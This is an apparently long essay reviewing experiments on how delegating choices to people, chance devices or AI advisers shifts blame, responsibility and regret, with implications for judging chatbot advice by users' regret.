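The hotel experiments show that people expect delegation to protect them from blame. In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) tested whether it does, using games that students in Zurich played for money. Each group of four had 20 points to divide. The first player could choose a fair division, which gave everyone 5 points, or an unfair one, which gave the first and second players 9 points each and the other two 1 point each. The first player could also delegate the decision to the second player, who stood to gain just as much from the unfair division.

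In the main version, one of the two players who stood to lose could then pay 1 point to take up to 7 points away from the others. When the first player had chosen the unfair division, punishers took an average of 4.27 points from the first player and 0.75 from the second. When the first player had delegated and the second had chosen the unfair division, punishers took 1.31 from the first and 3.96 from the second. Delegation reduced the first player's punishment by more than two thirds, but the total stayed at about 5 points because the punishment moved to the second player, much as people expected responsibility for the ice cream to move to Jenny.

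First players seem to have anticipated this. Only 17% of them delegated when nobody could punish them, compared with 56% when somebody could. Each version had only about 35 first players, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance. In a version with ten rounds, punishers did not become stricter with people who delegated, and delegation rose from 53% in the first five rounds to 66% in the last five.

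First players could also expect more points from delegating (5.93) than from making either choice themselves (about 4.8), so even a player who felt no shame would have delegated. The game measures blame and how people avoid it, but the researchers did not ask the first players how responsible they felt. It is also a poor match for the woman with two job offers, because nobody will fine her for choosing badly.

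### Delegates that can't be held to account

A chatbot can't lose its job for choosing a bad hotel or pay a fine, so in these respects it is more like the coin, or perhaps a subordinate, than the office manager. If people delegate mainly to those who can take responsibility, they should be reluctant to let a chatbot make decisions that affect others, because they would expect to get the blame themselves. They might be less reluctant if they think the company behind the chatbot can take responsibility for the outcome.

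Another version of Bartling and Fischbacher's game suggests what happens when the delegate can't be punished. The first player could leave the decision to a computerized die, which chose the unfair division 40% of the time. First players lost 4.64 points when they chose the unfair division themselves and 2.98 when the die chose it. Delegating to the die therefore removed about a third of their punishment, half as much as delegating to a person did. Punishers took hardly any more from the second player, who had no say. Whereas blame had shifted to the human delegate, here the total taken from the first two players fell from about 5 points to 3.7.

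Fewer first players delegated to the die (39%) than to a person (56%), but with so few players the difference could be due to chance. Since more than a third still thought delegating to the die was worthwhile, it seems too strong to conclude that delegation can reduce blame only if the delegate can take responsibility.

People may be even less demanding when a choice affects only themselves. Jang and Urminsky (2020), in *Entrusting Future to Others' Hands*, report that people are more likely to leave a choice to chance, an algorithm or another person when they will get the outcome, such as a cookie, later rather than immediately. Choosing a cookie carries little risk of blame, so this need not conflict with the coin-flip results, which came from people choosing for others. A manager who lets a chatbot decide whom to lay off may get little protection from blame, while the woman choosing between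 two jobs could still find it a relief to let the chatbot decide. Unlike a coin or a die, a chatbot gives reasons and appears to understand the problem, so the experiments with machine delegates in a later section are a better guide.

### Effort, expertise and the wish to choose

Difficult choices take more effort, so people may delegate them just to avoid the work. Steffel and Williams tried to rule this out with a scenario about choosing a new doctor. If people delegate decisions that aren't worth the effort, they should delegate less when they are bound for a year than when they can switch freely, because the choice matters more. The researchers found no reliable difference, while difficulty raised delegation from 29% to 44%. But participants rated the binding choice as only slightly more important (4.93 against 4.56 out of 7), so this was a weak test.

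*When Decisions Require Consideration, People Give Up Control* (Dykstra, Exley and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 674 people were much more likely to give up a choice when keeping it took effort. Participants faced a series of investment problems and could either pay 25 cents to have their own choice or accept, for free, the choice of an earlier participant who had mostly picked the popular options. Those who had already chosen an option for each problem, and only had to say whether it should stand, gave up their choice 31% of the time. Those who had to look through the options and pick one if they wanted to keep control gave it up 55% of the time.

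Anyone who kept control in either group would have been responsible for the result, so a wish to avoid responsibility doesn't easily explain the difference. When a random draw replaced Pat, people still gave up their choice less often if they had already made it (21%) than if they had to make it then (36%). These results don't fully separate effort from regret, because having to pick an option may itself make people worry about picking the wrong one. But they do suggest that some of what looks like fear of regret in experiments on difficult choices is reluctance to think about them.

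Freer, Friedman and Weidenholzer (2026), in *Motives for Delegating Financial Decisions*, found that effort mattered less. About 800 people in Britain made investment choices for real money, and for some of these they could pay 10 pence or £1 to copy what an earlier participant had chosen. The simplest choice was between two bets on a coin toss, identical except that one paid more for heads and the other more for tails. Neither skill nor effort could improve this choice, but about half of the participants paid to delegate it. For a complicated investment portfolio, the proportion was 11 percentage points higher. In a follow-up experiment, people could delegate only after they had made the choice themselves, so delegating saved them no work. This reduced delegation by only about 7 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance.

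The coin bet is close to a pure case of regret, because once the coin lands, the investor knows what the other bet would have paid. In the standard economic theory of regret, paying a stranger to choose between the bets is pointless, since it doesn't change the chances of ending up with the better one. Paying makes more sense if people also want to avoid feeling responsible. Freer and colleagues count the result as evidence of "blame shifting", but they use the term for any wish to avoid deciding personally and did not separate regret from other reasons.

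Some participants may also have thought, wrongly, that a stranger could be good at betting on coins. When participants saw only ratings of the earlier players' decision quality and appetite for risk, over 90% of those who delegated chose someone with a high quality rating. How people chose among the earlier players did not depend on the task's complexity, even though a high rating is no use for a coin toss. They may just have seen no reason to pick anyone else, but it is hard to be confident that they understood the bet and delegated only to avoid deciding.

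Even people who want to be rid of a decision usually care about who gets it, and expertise matters where it is relevant. In the dot experiment, the expert panel's accuracy affected delegation much more than whether other people's money was at stake. In another experiment by Dykstra and colleagues, people were 17 percentage points less likely to give up their choice when they knew that Pat made unusual choices.

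Most people also like to choose for themselves. In the earphone experiment, 72% of students kept even the difficult choice. In the dot experiment, participants earned less because they kept control too often. Steffel and Williams mention earlier research in which people would have preferred to choose for themselves even when they were more satisfied after someone else chose. They suggest that this is because the researchers had imposed the arrangement, and that people feel differently about giving up a choice voluntarily. If so, results from people who had a choice taken away may not apply to chatbot users, who ask for help.

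Delegation can also help people regardless of their motive. Someone who passes the dots to the 90% panel because she dreads letting her group down is still more likely to get the right answer. In another experiment by Steffel and Williams, students imagined shopping for tea. When there were 30 kinds, 37% bought one if they had to choose alone, and 86% did if a store employee could choose for them. With six kinds, the employee made no difference. The model in the previous section compared advice with deciding alone, but some people who ask for advice would otherwise not decide at all. If the woman had been so afraid of making the wrong choice that she let both job offers expire, even a mediocre recommendation could have left her better off.

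### Expected and actual relief

People may feel differently after delegating than they expect to. Steffel and Williams asked people to predict their responsibility for ice cream they never ate, and their regret if they had to choose it alone. They did not ask students who had delegated the choice of earphones whether they later wished they had the other pair. In a taste test, 200 volunteers picked a jelly bean or let an experimenter pick one, then rated how much they liked it. The researchers did not ask them about regret or responsibility.

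The predictions could be wrong. Steffel and Williams considered that people might feel more responsible after delegating, much as someone can blame herself for trusting bad advice. Participants in the pilot did not expect this, but they had only imagined being disappointed by an ice cream. After a year in her job, the woman may find it harder to think of it as the chatbot's doing. But expecting relief can be enough to make someone delegate, so people could keep handing over difficult choices to avoid regret even if they regret the results just as much.

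## Experiments on regret after someone else chose

In the late 1990s, two groups of psychologists disagreed about whether people regret a bad outcome less when they did not choose it. Connolly, Ordóñez and Coughlan (1997), in *Regret and Responsibility in the Evaluation of Decision Outcomes*, reported five experiments in which regret did not differ significantly depending on who had decided. If they were right, the woman would regret a bad job at the engineering firm equally whether she had picked it alone or an AI agent had accepted it for her. Low regret would then be a fairly reliable sign that the job had turned out well.

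Participants read about three students who had signed up for a required course and all ended up in section B, which was moderately good. Alan had started in section A, which was better. Bob had been in B all along, and Chuck had started in C, which was worse. In one version the students decided whether to switch, and in the other a computer reassigned them. Participants rated how happy each student would be with his section on a scale from −5 to 5. They expected Chuck to be the happiest and Alan the least happy, and their ratings hardly depended on whether the student or the computer had decided. Connolly and colleagues concluded that people react to how they reached an outcome, and that it matters little whether they made the decision themselves.

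Zeelenberg, van Dijk and Manstead (1998), in *Reconsidering the Relation between Regret and Responsibility*, objected that happiness is a poor measure of regret. One of the five experiments had asked about regret, but only whether Alan felt more of it than Bob. Participants thought he did in both versions, which leaves open whether Alan regretted the computer's decision as strongly as his own.

They therefore repeated the experiment with 60 Dutch students and asked about regret directly. In a second experiment, 80 students each read only about Alan. The table shows the average ratings for Alan when he had moved from the better section.

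| | First experiment: computer decided | First experiment: Alan decided | Second experiment: computer decided | Second experiment: Alan decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility (1 to 9) | 2.50 | 6.50 | 1.80 | 7.10 |
| Happiness (−5 to 5) | −3.50 | −2.97 | −2.80 | −2.40 |
| Regret (1 to 9) | 3.53 | 7.23 | 2.95 | 7.70 |
| Disappointment (1 to 9) | 7.43 | 6.10 | 7.30 | 6.15 |

The differences in happiness could easily be due to chance, as Connolly and colleagues would have expected. But regret was about twice as high when Alan had decided for himself. The vignette said he had done a lot of research before switching, and people expect careful decisions to cause less regret, so the gap might have been wider if he had chosen carelessly.

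Comparing vignettes side by side can mislead readers, but it can't explain the effect of who decided, because no reader in either experiment saw both the computer's decision and the student's. Comparison did apparently exaggerate the importance of where Alan started. In the first experiment, readers saw all three students at once and thought that Alan would feel much more regret than Bob. In the second, each reader saw only one student, and whether Alan had started in the better section made no reliable difference to regret.

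Happiness seems to have been linked to disappointment rather than regret. After allowing for the other ratings, participants who thought Alan was more disappointed also thought he was less happy (a correlation of −0.62 in the first experiment and −0.47 in the second), while regret and happiness were practically unrelated. If a researcher asks the woman how happy she is with her job, her answer may therefore depend much less on who chose it than her regret does. Lower regret would be a warning sign if she were no happier, or if she were just as disappointed.

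Zeelenberg and colleagues considered whether they had only shown that people know when to use the word "regret". They replied that regret and disappointment feel different and lead to different decisions. That is a reasonable defense of studying the two emotions separately, but it doesn't fully answer the worry about vignettes, because a reader who thinks "regret" means being sorry about one's own choice could give Alan a low rating without imagining how he feels.

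### What the two sides settled

Ordóñez and Connolly (2000) replied in *Regret and responsibility* with two new experiments that "largely confirmed" the effect of who decided on regret. They maintained that people can feel regret about decisions they did not make, that regret can be unrelated to how people evaluate the outcome, and that it may depend more on gains and losses relative to the status quo than on responsibility for them.

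The first two points are compatible with the 1998 results. Alan's regret after the computer's decision was 3.53 and 2.95 on a scale where 1 means none, and regret was unrelated to happiness. The third point fits less well, because in the first experiment Alan's regret was 3.70 points lower when the computer decided than when he did. Alan, who had lost a place in the better section, and Bob, who had lost nothing, differed by 2.50 points when the students decided but by only 0.83 when the computer did.

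In *Regret and responsibility resolved?* (2000), Zeelenberg, van Dijk and Manstead welcomed the replication but questioned the conclusions Ordóñez and Connolly drew from it. The two sides never agreed on whether regret without responsibility is possible, and in 2007 Zeelenberg and Pieters still denied that it is.

They did agree that responsibility makes regret stronger, and for judging advice this matters more than their disagreement. A regret score can mislead even if responsibility only makes regret stronger, and here the effect was large. Measured from the bottom of the scale, Alan's regret was 59% lower in the first experiment when the computer decided, and 71% lower in the second. In the milder version of the formula given earlier, half of regret depends on responsibility. That share now looks slightly low, at least for what people expect an imaginary student to feel.

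### When a computer picks the gamble

Wagner, Handke and colleagues (2012), in *An Experimental Decision-Making Paradigm to Distinguish Guilt and Regret*, measured regret over real outcomes. They had 22 people in Berlin play 128 rounds of a gambling game, each with two wheels of fortune that could win or lose up to 5 euros. The money was for the participant in half of the rounds and, in the other half, for Anastasia, a four-year-old Ukrainian girl who needed expensive medical treatment and for whom a charity was collecting donations. Before each round, participants learned from a message whether they or a computer would choose the wheel. The computer chose at random. Participants then saw the results of both wheels, and if they felt bad about the outcome, they rated several emotions from 0 to 10.

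| | For themselves: participant chose | For themselves: computer chose | For Anastasia: participant chose | For Anastasia: computer chose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | 5.07 | 0.19 | 5.54 | 0.19 |
| Regret | 4.63 | 1.88 | 5.07 | 1.69 |
| Guilt | 2.01 | 0.42 | 4.54 | 0.65 |
| Disappointment | 5.83 | 5.47 | 6.67 | 5.68 |

Regret was 59% lower when the computer chose for the participant and 67% lower when it chose for Anastasia, close to the figures for Alan. In nearly all the analyzed rounds, both wheels had almost the same expected value, so participants could not have chosen much better or worse than the computer did. The experiment therefore shows that regret can fall substantially even when the decision is no better.

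About a third of regret remained when people felt almost no responsibility. The earlier model assumed an equally large reduction for the harmful adviser. A machine that made the choice itself could therefore make mistakes 50% more often than its users would and still halve their regret.

Participants who had picked a wheel also felt fairly responsible for the result, even though it was entirely a matter of luck. When participants played for themselves, those who felt more responsible reported much more regret (a correlation of 0.77). Disappointment changed less than regret, as the model predicts. It was slightly lower when the computer chose, whereas readers expected Alan to be more disappointed, so it is hard to say from these studies whether disappointment tends to rise or fall when another party decides.

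With only 22 participants, the percentages are rough. Participants also rated responsibility and regret in the same rounds, which may have led them to make the two ratings consistent. More importantly for the woman's case, the computer took over whether participants wanted it to or not, so they had no decision to delegate that they could later regret.

### Sharing a choice with a group

People can also give up part of a decision. El Zein and Bahrami (2020), in *Joining a group diverts regret and responsibility away from the individual*, ran an online game with 125 people, then repeated it with 496 others. In each of 48 rounds, participants decided whether to play alone or in a group of five, then picked one of two lotteries. In a group, the lottery with the most votes counted. The other members' votes came from recordings of earlier participants.

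About half of the participants almost always played alone or almost always played in a group. The rest were more likely to join a group after losing alone than after winning alone, perhaps because they wanted protection from regret. But people who had lost in a group were also more likely to go back to playing alone, so many may simply have tried something different after a loss. There was some evidence that worse outcomes made people who had played alone more likely to join a group, while the size of the outcome had no detectable effect on people already in one. This fits the idea that groups offer protection from regret, but the effect was clear only in the larger experiment and in the two experiments combined.

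In the larger experiment, participants in groups paid less attention to anticipated regret when they picked a lottery. They also paid less attention to expected value in both experiments. El Zein and Bahrami mention that people may have put in less effort when four others were voting, which would explain both changes without people feeling less responsible. Less effort would also mean that sharing a decision can make the decision worse. If the woman expects the chatbot to share the responsibility, she may compare the two jobs less carefully than she would alone.

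Despite the paper's title, participants never rated their regret or responsibility. The researchers inferred both from participants' choices. For instance, people relied less on expected value after losing alone than after winning alone, but people who had voted with the majority of a group showed no such difference. The researchers suggest that groups protect people from negative emotions, and that this protection may also stop people from learning from their mistakes. The second suggestion does not fit the finding well, since the people who lost alone chose less well in the next round. Better evidence that groups reduce regret comes from earlier lottery experiments that El Zein and Bahrami cite, in which people rated both their regret and their responsibility lower when they played collectively.

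### The evidence on delegation in a meta-analysis

*Decision avoidance and post-decision regret* (Han, Quadflieg and Ludwig, 2023) combined 59 comparisons from 13 papers to test whether people feel less regret when they avoid a decision. Avoidance included keeping the status quo, doing nothing, and letting someone else choose. On average, regret was 0.23 standard deviations lower after avoiding a decision (95% confidence interval from 0.48 lower to 0.01 higher, p = 0.063). The true effect may be smaller, because a statistical test suggested that results showing a reduction were more likely to be published.

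Most of the reduction came from the 33 comparisons in which people kept the status quo, where regret was 0.45 standard deviations lower. The other 26 showed no overall effect (0.02 standard deviations higher). Han and colleagues point out that each kind of avoidance gives people something else to blame, such as a norm, an earlier decision or another person. Since only keeping the status quo reliably reduced regret, they argue that having something else to blame does not seem to be enough.

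This conclusion is sensible for avoidance in general, but it tells us little about delegation. Only two of the 59 comparisons concerned delegation, and both came from the same paper, so Han and colleagues did not calculate an average. The paper was almost certainly by Wagner and colleagues, since it is the only one of the 13 that Han and colleagues cite in connection with delegation. Its two comparisons would be the rounds played for oneself and those played for Anastasia, and both showed less regret when the computer chose. Han and colleagues also describe ten studies that they could not include in the calculations. The only one on delegation is the reply by Ordóñez and Connolly, which Han and colleagues also count as showing reduced regret.

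All of the review's results on delegation point toward less regret, but neither study is about people who chose to delegate. The 26 comparisons that showed no overall effect mostly concern people who did nothing. Someone who fails to act can blame circumstances but has no other decision-maker to blame. The meta-analysis is therefore not evidence that delegation fails to reduce regret, nor is it strong evidence that it does.

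Wagner and colleagues' experiment also suggests that people can regret an outcome less without having anyone to blame. Regret fell when a computer picked at random between two equally good gambles, even though nobody can reasonably blame a computer for such a choice. Blame may still reduce regret in other cases. *Regret, blame, and division of responsibility in games* (Vravosinos, 2023) reports experimental evidence that players regret a poor move less when they can blame another player for missing a reply that would have left at least one of them better off and neither worse off.

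Han and colleagues found that avoiding a decision clearly made regret worse in one circumstance, when keeping the status quo had already turned out badly. People who kept it again felt 1.40 standard deviations more regret than those who changed. This estimate relies on four comparisons, none of which involved delegation, but the reasoning could also apply to advice. If the chatbot had talked the woman into a bad job two years earlier, she might feel that she should have known better than to listen to it again.

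### Following bad advice against one's own inclination

Unlike Wagner and colleagues' participants, people who take advice make the final choice themselves. In *Kicking Yourself*, Woolley and Sah (2025) found that people who went against their own inclination to follow someone else's bad advice felt more culpable (roughly, more responsible for the bad outcome) than people who chose badly on their own. According to Neuroscience News, Sah said that people often assume a suggestion will shield them from responsibility or regret, but that you feel worse if you "ignored what you knew was the better choice".

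Their explanation is that someone who has overruled her own inclination easily thinks of the option she had favored. Suppose the woman was leaning toward the insurer until the chatbot persuaded her otherwise. When the engineering job goes wrong, she can easily imagine having chosen differently, because she remembers that she almost did. The outcome then seems more avoidable, and she feels she had more control over it, than if she had favored the engineering firm from the start.

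People who compared the two situations side by side instead expected to feel less culpable after following someone else. The participants in Steffel and Williams's pilot likewise expected to feel less responsible for a flavor that Jenny had picked. People deciding whether to follow advice usually make a similar comparison. The woman can picture failing with the chatbot's choice and failing with her own, and she may think the first would be easier to bear. Later she experiences only one of them, so she could follow the chatbot to avoid regret and end up with more of it.

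The result is weaker evidence against the idea that advice shifts responsibility than it first appears, because the people who followed advice also gave up an option they had favored, while the others kept theirs. People who talk themselves out of their first choice might feel just as culpable as those who followed advice, and people whose adviser agrees with them might feel less culpable than people with no adviser. The advisers also had no expertise and the decisions involved small lotteries, so the result may not hold for someone who defers to a specialist about a career.

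Matarazzo and colleagues cite research on careers that also goes against the idea that not choosing protects people from regret. In three studies, people who had not chosen their occupation, because of family or social constraints, regretted it more than people who had. The reason may simply be that their work suited them less. A law career probably suits someone whose parents insisted on it less than it suits someone who chose it freely, so the studies do not isolate the effect of who chose. They do show that any relief from not having chosen can be too small to make up for a poor fit.

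In Behavioral Scientist's *“Just Following Orders” Doesn't Let You Off the Hook Psychologically*, Maayan Malter discusses five studies that are harder to reconcile with the computer experiments. Participants faced moral dilemmas in which someone died, such as which person a self-driving car should hit. Those who had to follow orders felt more culpable than those who chose for themselves. The researchers defined culpability as a combination of responsibility, regret and guilt, so a difference in guilt could explain part of the result.

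### Why the findings differ

The findings disagree largely because the experiments differed in who had the final say and whether the person already had a favorite. Regret fell by well over half when a computer had the final say, both in reassigning Alan and in picking a wheel. Alan had started in the better section, but he had not chosen it and only learned later how good it was. Wagner and colleagues' participants knew before they saw the wheels that the computer would choose, so they had little reason to form a preference.

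Woolley and Sah's participants, who had a favorite and were free to keep it, felt more culpable. The vignettes by Matarazzo and colleagues about a forced career choice suggest that losing a favorite can cause regret even if the person could not have kept it. The self-blame that Woolley and Sah describe probably depends on having been free to keep the favorite.

The studies of people following orders don't fit this pattern, because participants still felt more culpable even though someone else made the final decision. Harm to others can't fully explain this, because guilt over Anastasia's losses nearly vanished when the computer chose. A more likely reason is that participants only watched the computer carry out its decision, whereas people who follow an order have to act on it themselves. If so, the woman might feel less responsible if an AI agent accepted the job for her than if it told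 her to accept and she signed the contract herself.

None of these studies covers people who have no favorite, ask for advice and follow it. Many people who consult a chatbot about two similar job offers may well be in this position. They make the final choice, so they can't disown it as easily as Alan can, but they also have no rejected favorite to think about. I expect their regret to fall somewhat, but less than in the computer experiments.

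These experiments also don't show how an adviser's expertise affects regret. The computers chose arbitrarily, and Woolley and Sah's advisers knew no more than the people they advised. Decision justification theory predicts that respected experts would reduce self-blame more, because following them is easier to defend. Expertise could even reverse Woolley and Sah's result, since a person who abandons her own hunch for an expert's opinion may feel that she acted sensibly. Studies of patients whose doctors chose their treatment are better suited to detecting this effect.

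An experiment could test these explanations together. Researchers would record which of two options each participant prefers, then randomly assign an adviser who agrees or disagrees. The adviser would be an expert or a novice, and the recommendation would be binding for some participants and optional for others. Everyone whose option did badly would lose the same amount and then rate their regret, responsibility and happiness. The analysis would have to include participants who ignored optional advice.

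If Woolley and Sah's result holds for chatbots, regret scores would be biased against advisers that change people's minds. An adviser can improve choices between two jobs only by persuading some people to switch. Suppose that 40 of 100 users would take the worse job if they chose alone. A good adviser persuades 30 of them to switch to the better job but also talks 10 of the other 60 into the worse one, so 20 users now take the worse job instead of 40. If the 10 who gave up the better job blame themselves 50% more than people who chose alone, they each score 9 for regret instead of 6. Assuming users who took the better job score 0, mean regret among all 100 users is then 1.5, compared with 1.2 without the extra self-blame.

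Another adviser agrees with whatever each user already prefers. It prevents no mistakes, so 40 users still take the worse option. But if its agreement reduces their felt responsibility to five eighths, mean regret is also 1.5. That is a somewhat larger reduction than Reb and Connolly's American students expected from careful research. The numbers are invented, but they show how an adviser that halves its users' mistakes could get the same regret score as one that only tells them they are right.

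## Experiments in which the adviser or delegate is a machine

A chatbot may seem to know better than its user, unlike the computers in the experiments above. That could make a bad outcome easier to excuse. But since nobody can hold a chatbot to account, users may feel they can be angry only with themselves.

### Regret after bad advice

In *Following wrong suggestions*, Beretta, Zancanaro and Lepri (2019) asked people to imagine that their smartphone had stopped working. In the scenario, they went to a shop intending to buy one model but bought another at the same price because either a clerk or an algorithm-based website recommended it. They later realized that their first choice would have suited them better. Participants rated their responsibility, regret, disappointment and guilt from 1 to 10, then did so again for a second scenario set a year later.

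People who followed the website's advice felt less responsible for the choice than people who followed the clerk's. Average responsibility ratings were 6.6 and 8.4 in the first scenario (p = 0.09), and 6.4 and 8.1 in the second (p = 0.04). Regret, disappointment and guilt did not differ reliably. If these results hold, a machine's advice can make people feel less responsible without reducing their regret, and low regret would be a more reliable sign of a good decision than the earlier model suggests.

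The study is too small to show this. The researchers started with 85 participants and kept 38. They removed 26 for giving inconsistent answers about how sorry and how satisfied they were. Everyone gave those answers after reading about the clerk or the website, so removing people on that basis could have distorted the comparison. Responsibility was about a quarter lower with the website, measured from the bottom of the scale. Even if regret fell by the same proportion, 38 people could easily be too few to detect it. If only half of regret depends on responsibility, regret would fall by about an eighth.

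The difference in responsibility is uncertain. Participants twice answered two questions about each of the four feelings, which allows 16 comparisons between the website and the clerk. One p-value of 0.04 among so many could well be due to chance. Answers also varied much more with the website (a standard deviation of 3.2, against 1.6 with the clerk), so some participants may have felt almost no responsibility while others accepted nearly all of it. A chatbot might likewise make only some of its users feel less responsible.

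The shoppers had also given up a favorite, which Woolley and Sah found makes people feel more culpable. This may be one reason ratings were high whoever gave the advice.

Stachowicz and Idzikowska ran a larger vignette experiment, with 212 people and three stories, about plane tickets, a winter jacket and a stock market investment. In the plane ticket story, an AI algorithm or a human expert advises the reader to put off buying because prices may fall. Some participants read that they waited and the price rose from 542 to 778 złoty. Others read that they ignored the advice and bought at once, and the price then fell from 778 to 542.

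Stachowicz and Idzikowska had predicted more regret after bad advice from a human expert than from an AI. On a scale from 1 to 5, regret after following bad advice averaged 4.10 with the AI and 3.96 with the expert (p = .146). After rejecting good advice, it averaged 3.93 with the AI and 4.07 with the expert (p = .179). These small gaps run in opposite directions, and the difference between them was just statistically significant (p = .049), but the researchers caution against reading much into it.

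Judging by the reported standard errors, the true average regret after following bad advice is probably between 0.05 points lower and 0.33 points higher with the AI than with the expert. So the AI probably didn't protect people from regret much better than the expert did, at least as measured on this scale.

The measure was Marcatto and Ferrante's Regret Index, in which weaker felt responsibility could cancel out a stronger wish to have chosen differently. The scale also had low internal consistency (0.26 to 0.51), and random error makes real differences look smaller. In standard deviations, a true difference shrinks to about half its size at a reliability of 0.26 and to about 70% at 0.51. Averaging over three stories makes up for some of this.

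Participants regretted following bad advice about as much as rejecting good advice (4.03 and 4.00 on average). If following advice were a strong excuse, they should have regretted it less. But the experiment can't isolate the effect of following advice, because the advice was wrong whenever people followed it and right whenever they rejected it. Irritation with a bad adviser could have affected the regret of those who followed the advice, and embarrassment at ignoring a good one could have affected the regret of those who rejected it.

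Stachowicz and Idzikowska recommend that future studies vary separately whether the advice is followed and whether it is good. This is impossible with only two options if every reader is to have reason for regret, because anyone who follows advice and would have done better with the other option has followed bad advice. With a third option, a reader could reject bad advice and still have something to regret. For example, an algorithm could recommend the most expensive of three flights, and she could buy the second most expensive instead.

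Participants did distinguish between advisers that were right and wrong when asked whether they would take the same adviser's advice next time. They averaged 3.75 out of 5 after rejecting good advice and 1.95 after following bad advice. This is unsurprising, since the stories revealed who had been right. But it suggests that when people learn how both options turned out, their willingness to use a chatbot again may reflect its accuracy more closely than their regret does.

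Nobody in either experiment decided without advice. The AI and the human may have reduced regret by the same amount, or neither may have reduced it at all.

### Using AI instead of asking a person

Kornowicz and colleagues did find a clear difference in regret in the vignette about a new consultant whose report disappoints a client. Their 245 participants answered the Decision Regret Scale, which had much better internal consistency here (0.89). The table shows the averages converted to the scale's usual range of 0 to 100.

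| | Others at the firm usually ask an analyst | Others at the firm usually use AI |
|---|---|---|
| Consultant used an AI tool | 83 | 73 |
| Consultant asked a senior analyst | 55 | 56 |

Using AI raised regret by about 22 points after allowing for norms and participants' backgrounds. Going against the firm's usual practice raised it by about 6 points on average, but the table shows this increase almost entirely among people who used AI. Whether the consultant had learned the usual practice from a superior or from colleagues made no reliable difference.

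Kornowicz and colleagues compare this with earlier experiments by Bogard and Shu on medical and sports decisions. In those experiments, going against the norm mattered more than using an algorithm, and people even favored the algorithm when using it was normal. So the extra regret that comes with AI may not be permanent. If chatbots become a usual source of career advice, their users may report less regret than they do now, even if the advice is no better.

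Participants' written explanations suggest why the AI tool caused more regret. People who had imagined using it expressed regret more often, and they defended the choice by saying that AI was quicker and easier or that they hadn't wanted to bother an expert. People who had imagined asking the analyst were more likely to say that experts produce better work. When using AI was the norm, some of them blamed the analyst. Asked how they would justify themselves to their manager, participants in both situations often said they had overestimated their adviser.

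Kornowicz and colleagues conclude that people blame technology less than they blame other people, and that this increases regret when they choose AI. This is plausible, but the researchers inferred it from participants' written answers and did not ask them to rate blame.

A simpler explanation is also possible, because the forgone option in this vignette is the other adviser. If participants thought a senior analyst would have written a better report than an AI tool, then they gave up more by using the tool and would regret it more, even if they felt equally responsible either way. One participant admitted to having believed that AI "could do the job of a senior analyst". The woman with two job offers is different because any regret she feels is mainly about which job she took. She would be closer to the consultant if she wished she had asked a career adviser instead.

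### Punishment and blame by others

In *Hiding Behind Machines*, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022) tested whether people escape punishment by delegating to a machine. At a German university, 149 people had up to five minutes to solve ten visual puzzles. Each then decided whether their own answers or a delegate's would determine another participant's pay. The delegate was another person for some and an algorithm for others. The researchers programmed the algorithm to be exactly as accurate as the people in the room. The computer then picked one puzzle at random, and the other participant received extra money if the answer to that puzzle was right.

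Before learning what had happened, the participants whose pay was at stake said how they would treat the decision-maker in each case. They could add or remove up to 40 points, worth 4 euros.

| | Decision-maker used own answers | Decision-maker delegated |
|---|---|---|
| Human delegate, wrong answer | +7.29 | +8.26 |
| Machine delegate, wrong answer | +8.53 | +12.96 |
| Human delegate, right answer | +20.28 | +20.94 |
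| Machine delegate, right answer | +23.78 | +27.00 |

After a wrong answer, people who had delegated to the machine received 4.43 points more than people who had used their own work (p = .041). Delegating to a person made a difference of 0.97 points (p = .559). Feier and colleagues conclude that people can avoid punishment more easily by delegating to machines than to other people.

That conclusion needs a direct comparison of the two differences, which Feier and colleagues do not report. A rough calculation from their figures gives a p-value of about 0.2, so the apparent advantage of machines over human delegates could easily be due to chance. Participants also gave decision-makers 3.22 points more for delegating to the machine than to a person when the answer was right (p = .106), so they may have slightly approved of using the algorithm whatever the result. On average, they rewarded decision-makers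 even for wrong answers, so "less punishment" mostly means a larger reward.

When the delegate was an algorithm, 56% of participants delegated, compared with 46% when it was a person, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .28). Those who thought they had made more mistakes in the puzzles were more likely to delegate, which suggests that most were trying to get the right answer for the other participant. Participants also played only once, so they could not learn how delegating affected their pay. In one version of Bartling and Fischbacher's game, people delegated more as the rounds went on.

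Bartling and Fischbacher found that delegating to a person removed more than two thirds of the punishment, but in the puzzle experiment it removed almost none. In Bartling and Fischbacher's game, the delegate had deliberately chosen an unfair division, and punishers could take money from the delegate instead. In the puzzle experiment, the delegate had only made a mistake, and participants could change only the decision-maker's pay. Someone who gets a bad result from a chatbot is usually in the second situation, because the people affected can punish the user but not the chatbot.

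In *Intelligence brings responsibility*, Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023) studied how people assign blame when a machine only advises. In their main study, 746 people read about a driver whose car had an AI assistant that was either active or inactive. Participants rated the driver's responsibility and the assistant's on scales from −100 to 100. Whether the active assistant helped by speaking or by vibrating the steering wheel made no difference to the results.

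When the car crashed, the driver's rating was 28 points lower with an active assistant than with an inactive one, and the assistant's was 47 points higher. When the driver avoided a crash, the driver's rating was 43 points lower and the assistant's was 137 points higher. Participants thus shared credit even more readily than blame, although most called the assistant a mere tool.

If drivers judge themselves as these observers judge them, an assistant should reduce their pride in a good outcome at least as much as their regret over a bad one. That would fit the model's prediction about pride, although drivers may be less willing than observers to share credit for their successes.

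Longin and colleagues repeated the crash vignette with a warning system that did not use AI and concluded that only AI shares responsibility with the driver. The ratings of the systems support this well, since the AI assistant was rated more responsible when it was active and the ordinary system was not. The drivers' ratings are less convincing, because they were also 17 points lower when the ordinary system was active. This difference was not reliable in the researchers' regression (p = 0.156), but they also report a range of about 6 to 29 points for it, which overlaps the range for AI (17 to 38). Perhaps any device that takes part in the driving makes the driver look somewhat less responsible.

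### More responsibility with an AI teammate

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports what looks like the opposite result. In four vignette studies, 1,801 participants read about a bank employee who processed loans with either an AI system or a human colleague. An audit then found that the team had made a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants, but not which of the two had caused it. Participants rated the employee's responsibility from 0 to 100.

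Participants put more responsibility on the human employee when the teammate was an AI than when it was a human colleague, by 7 to about 14 points. They did the same when they imagined being the employee themselves. In one study, they took an average of 58.85 points of responsibility with an AI teammate and 48.49 with a colleague. The size of the harm made no reliable difference, with similar results for falsifying clients' finances and misnumbering their files.

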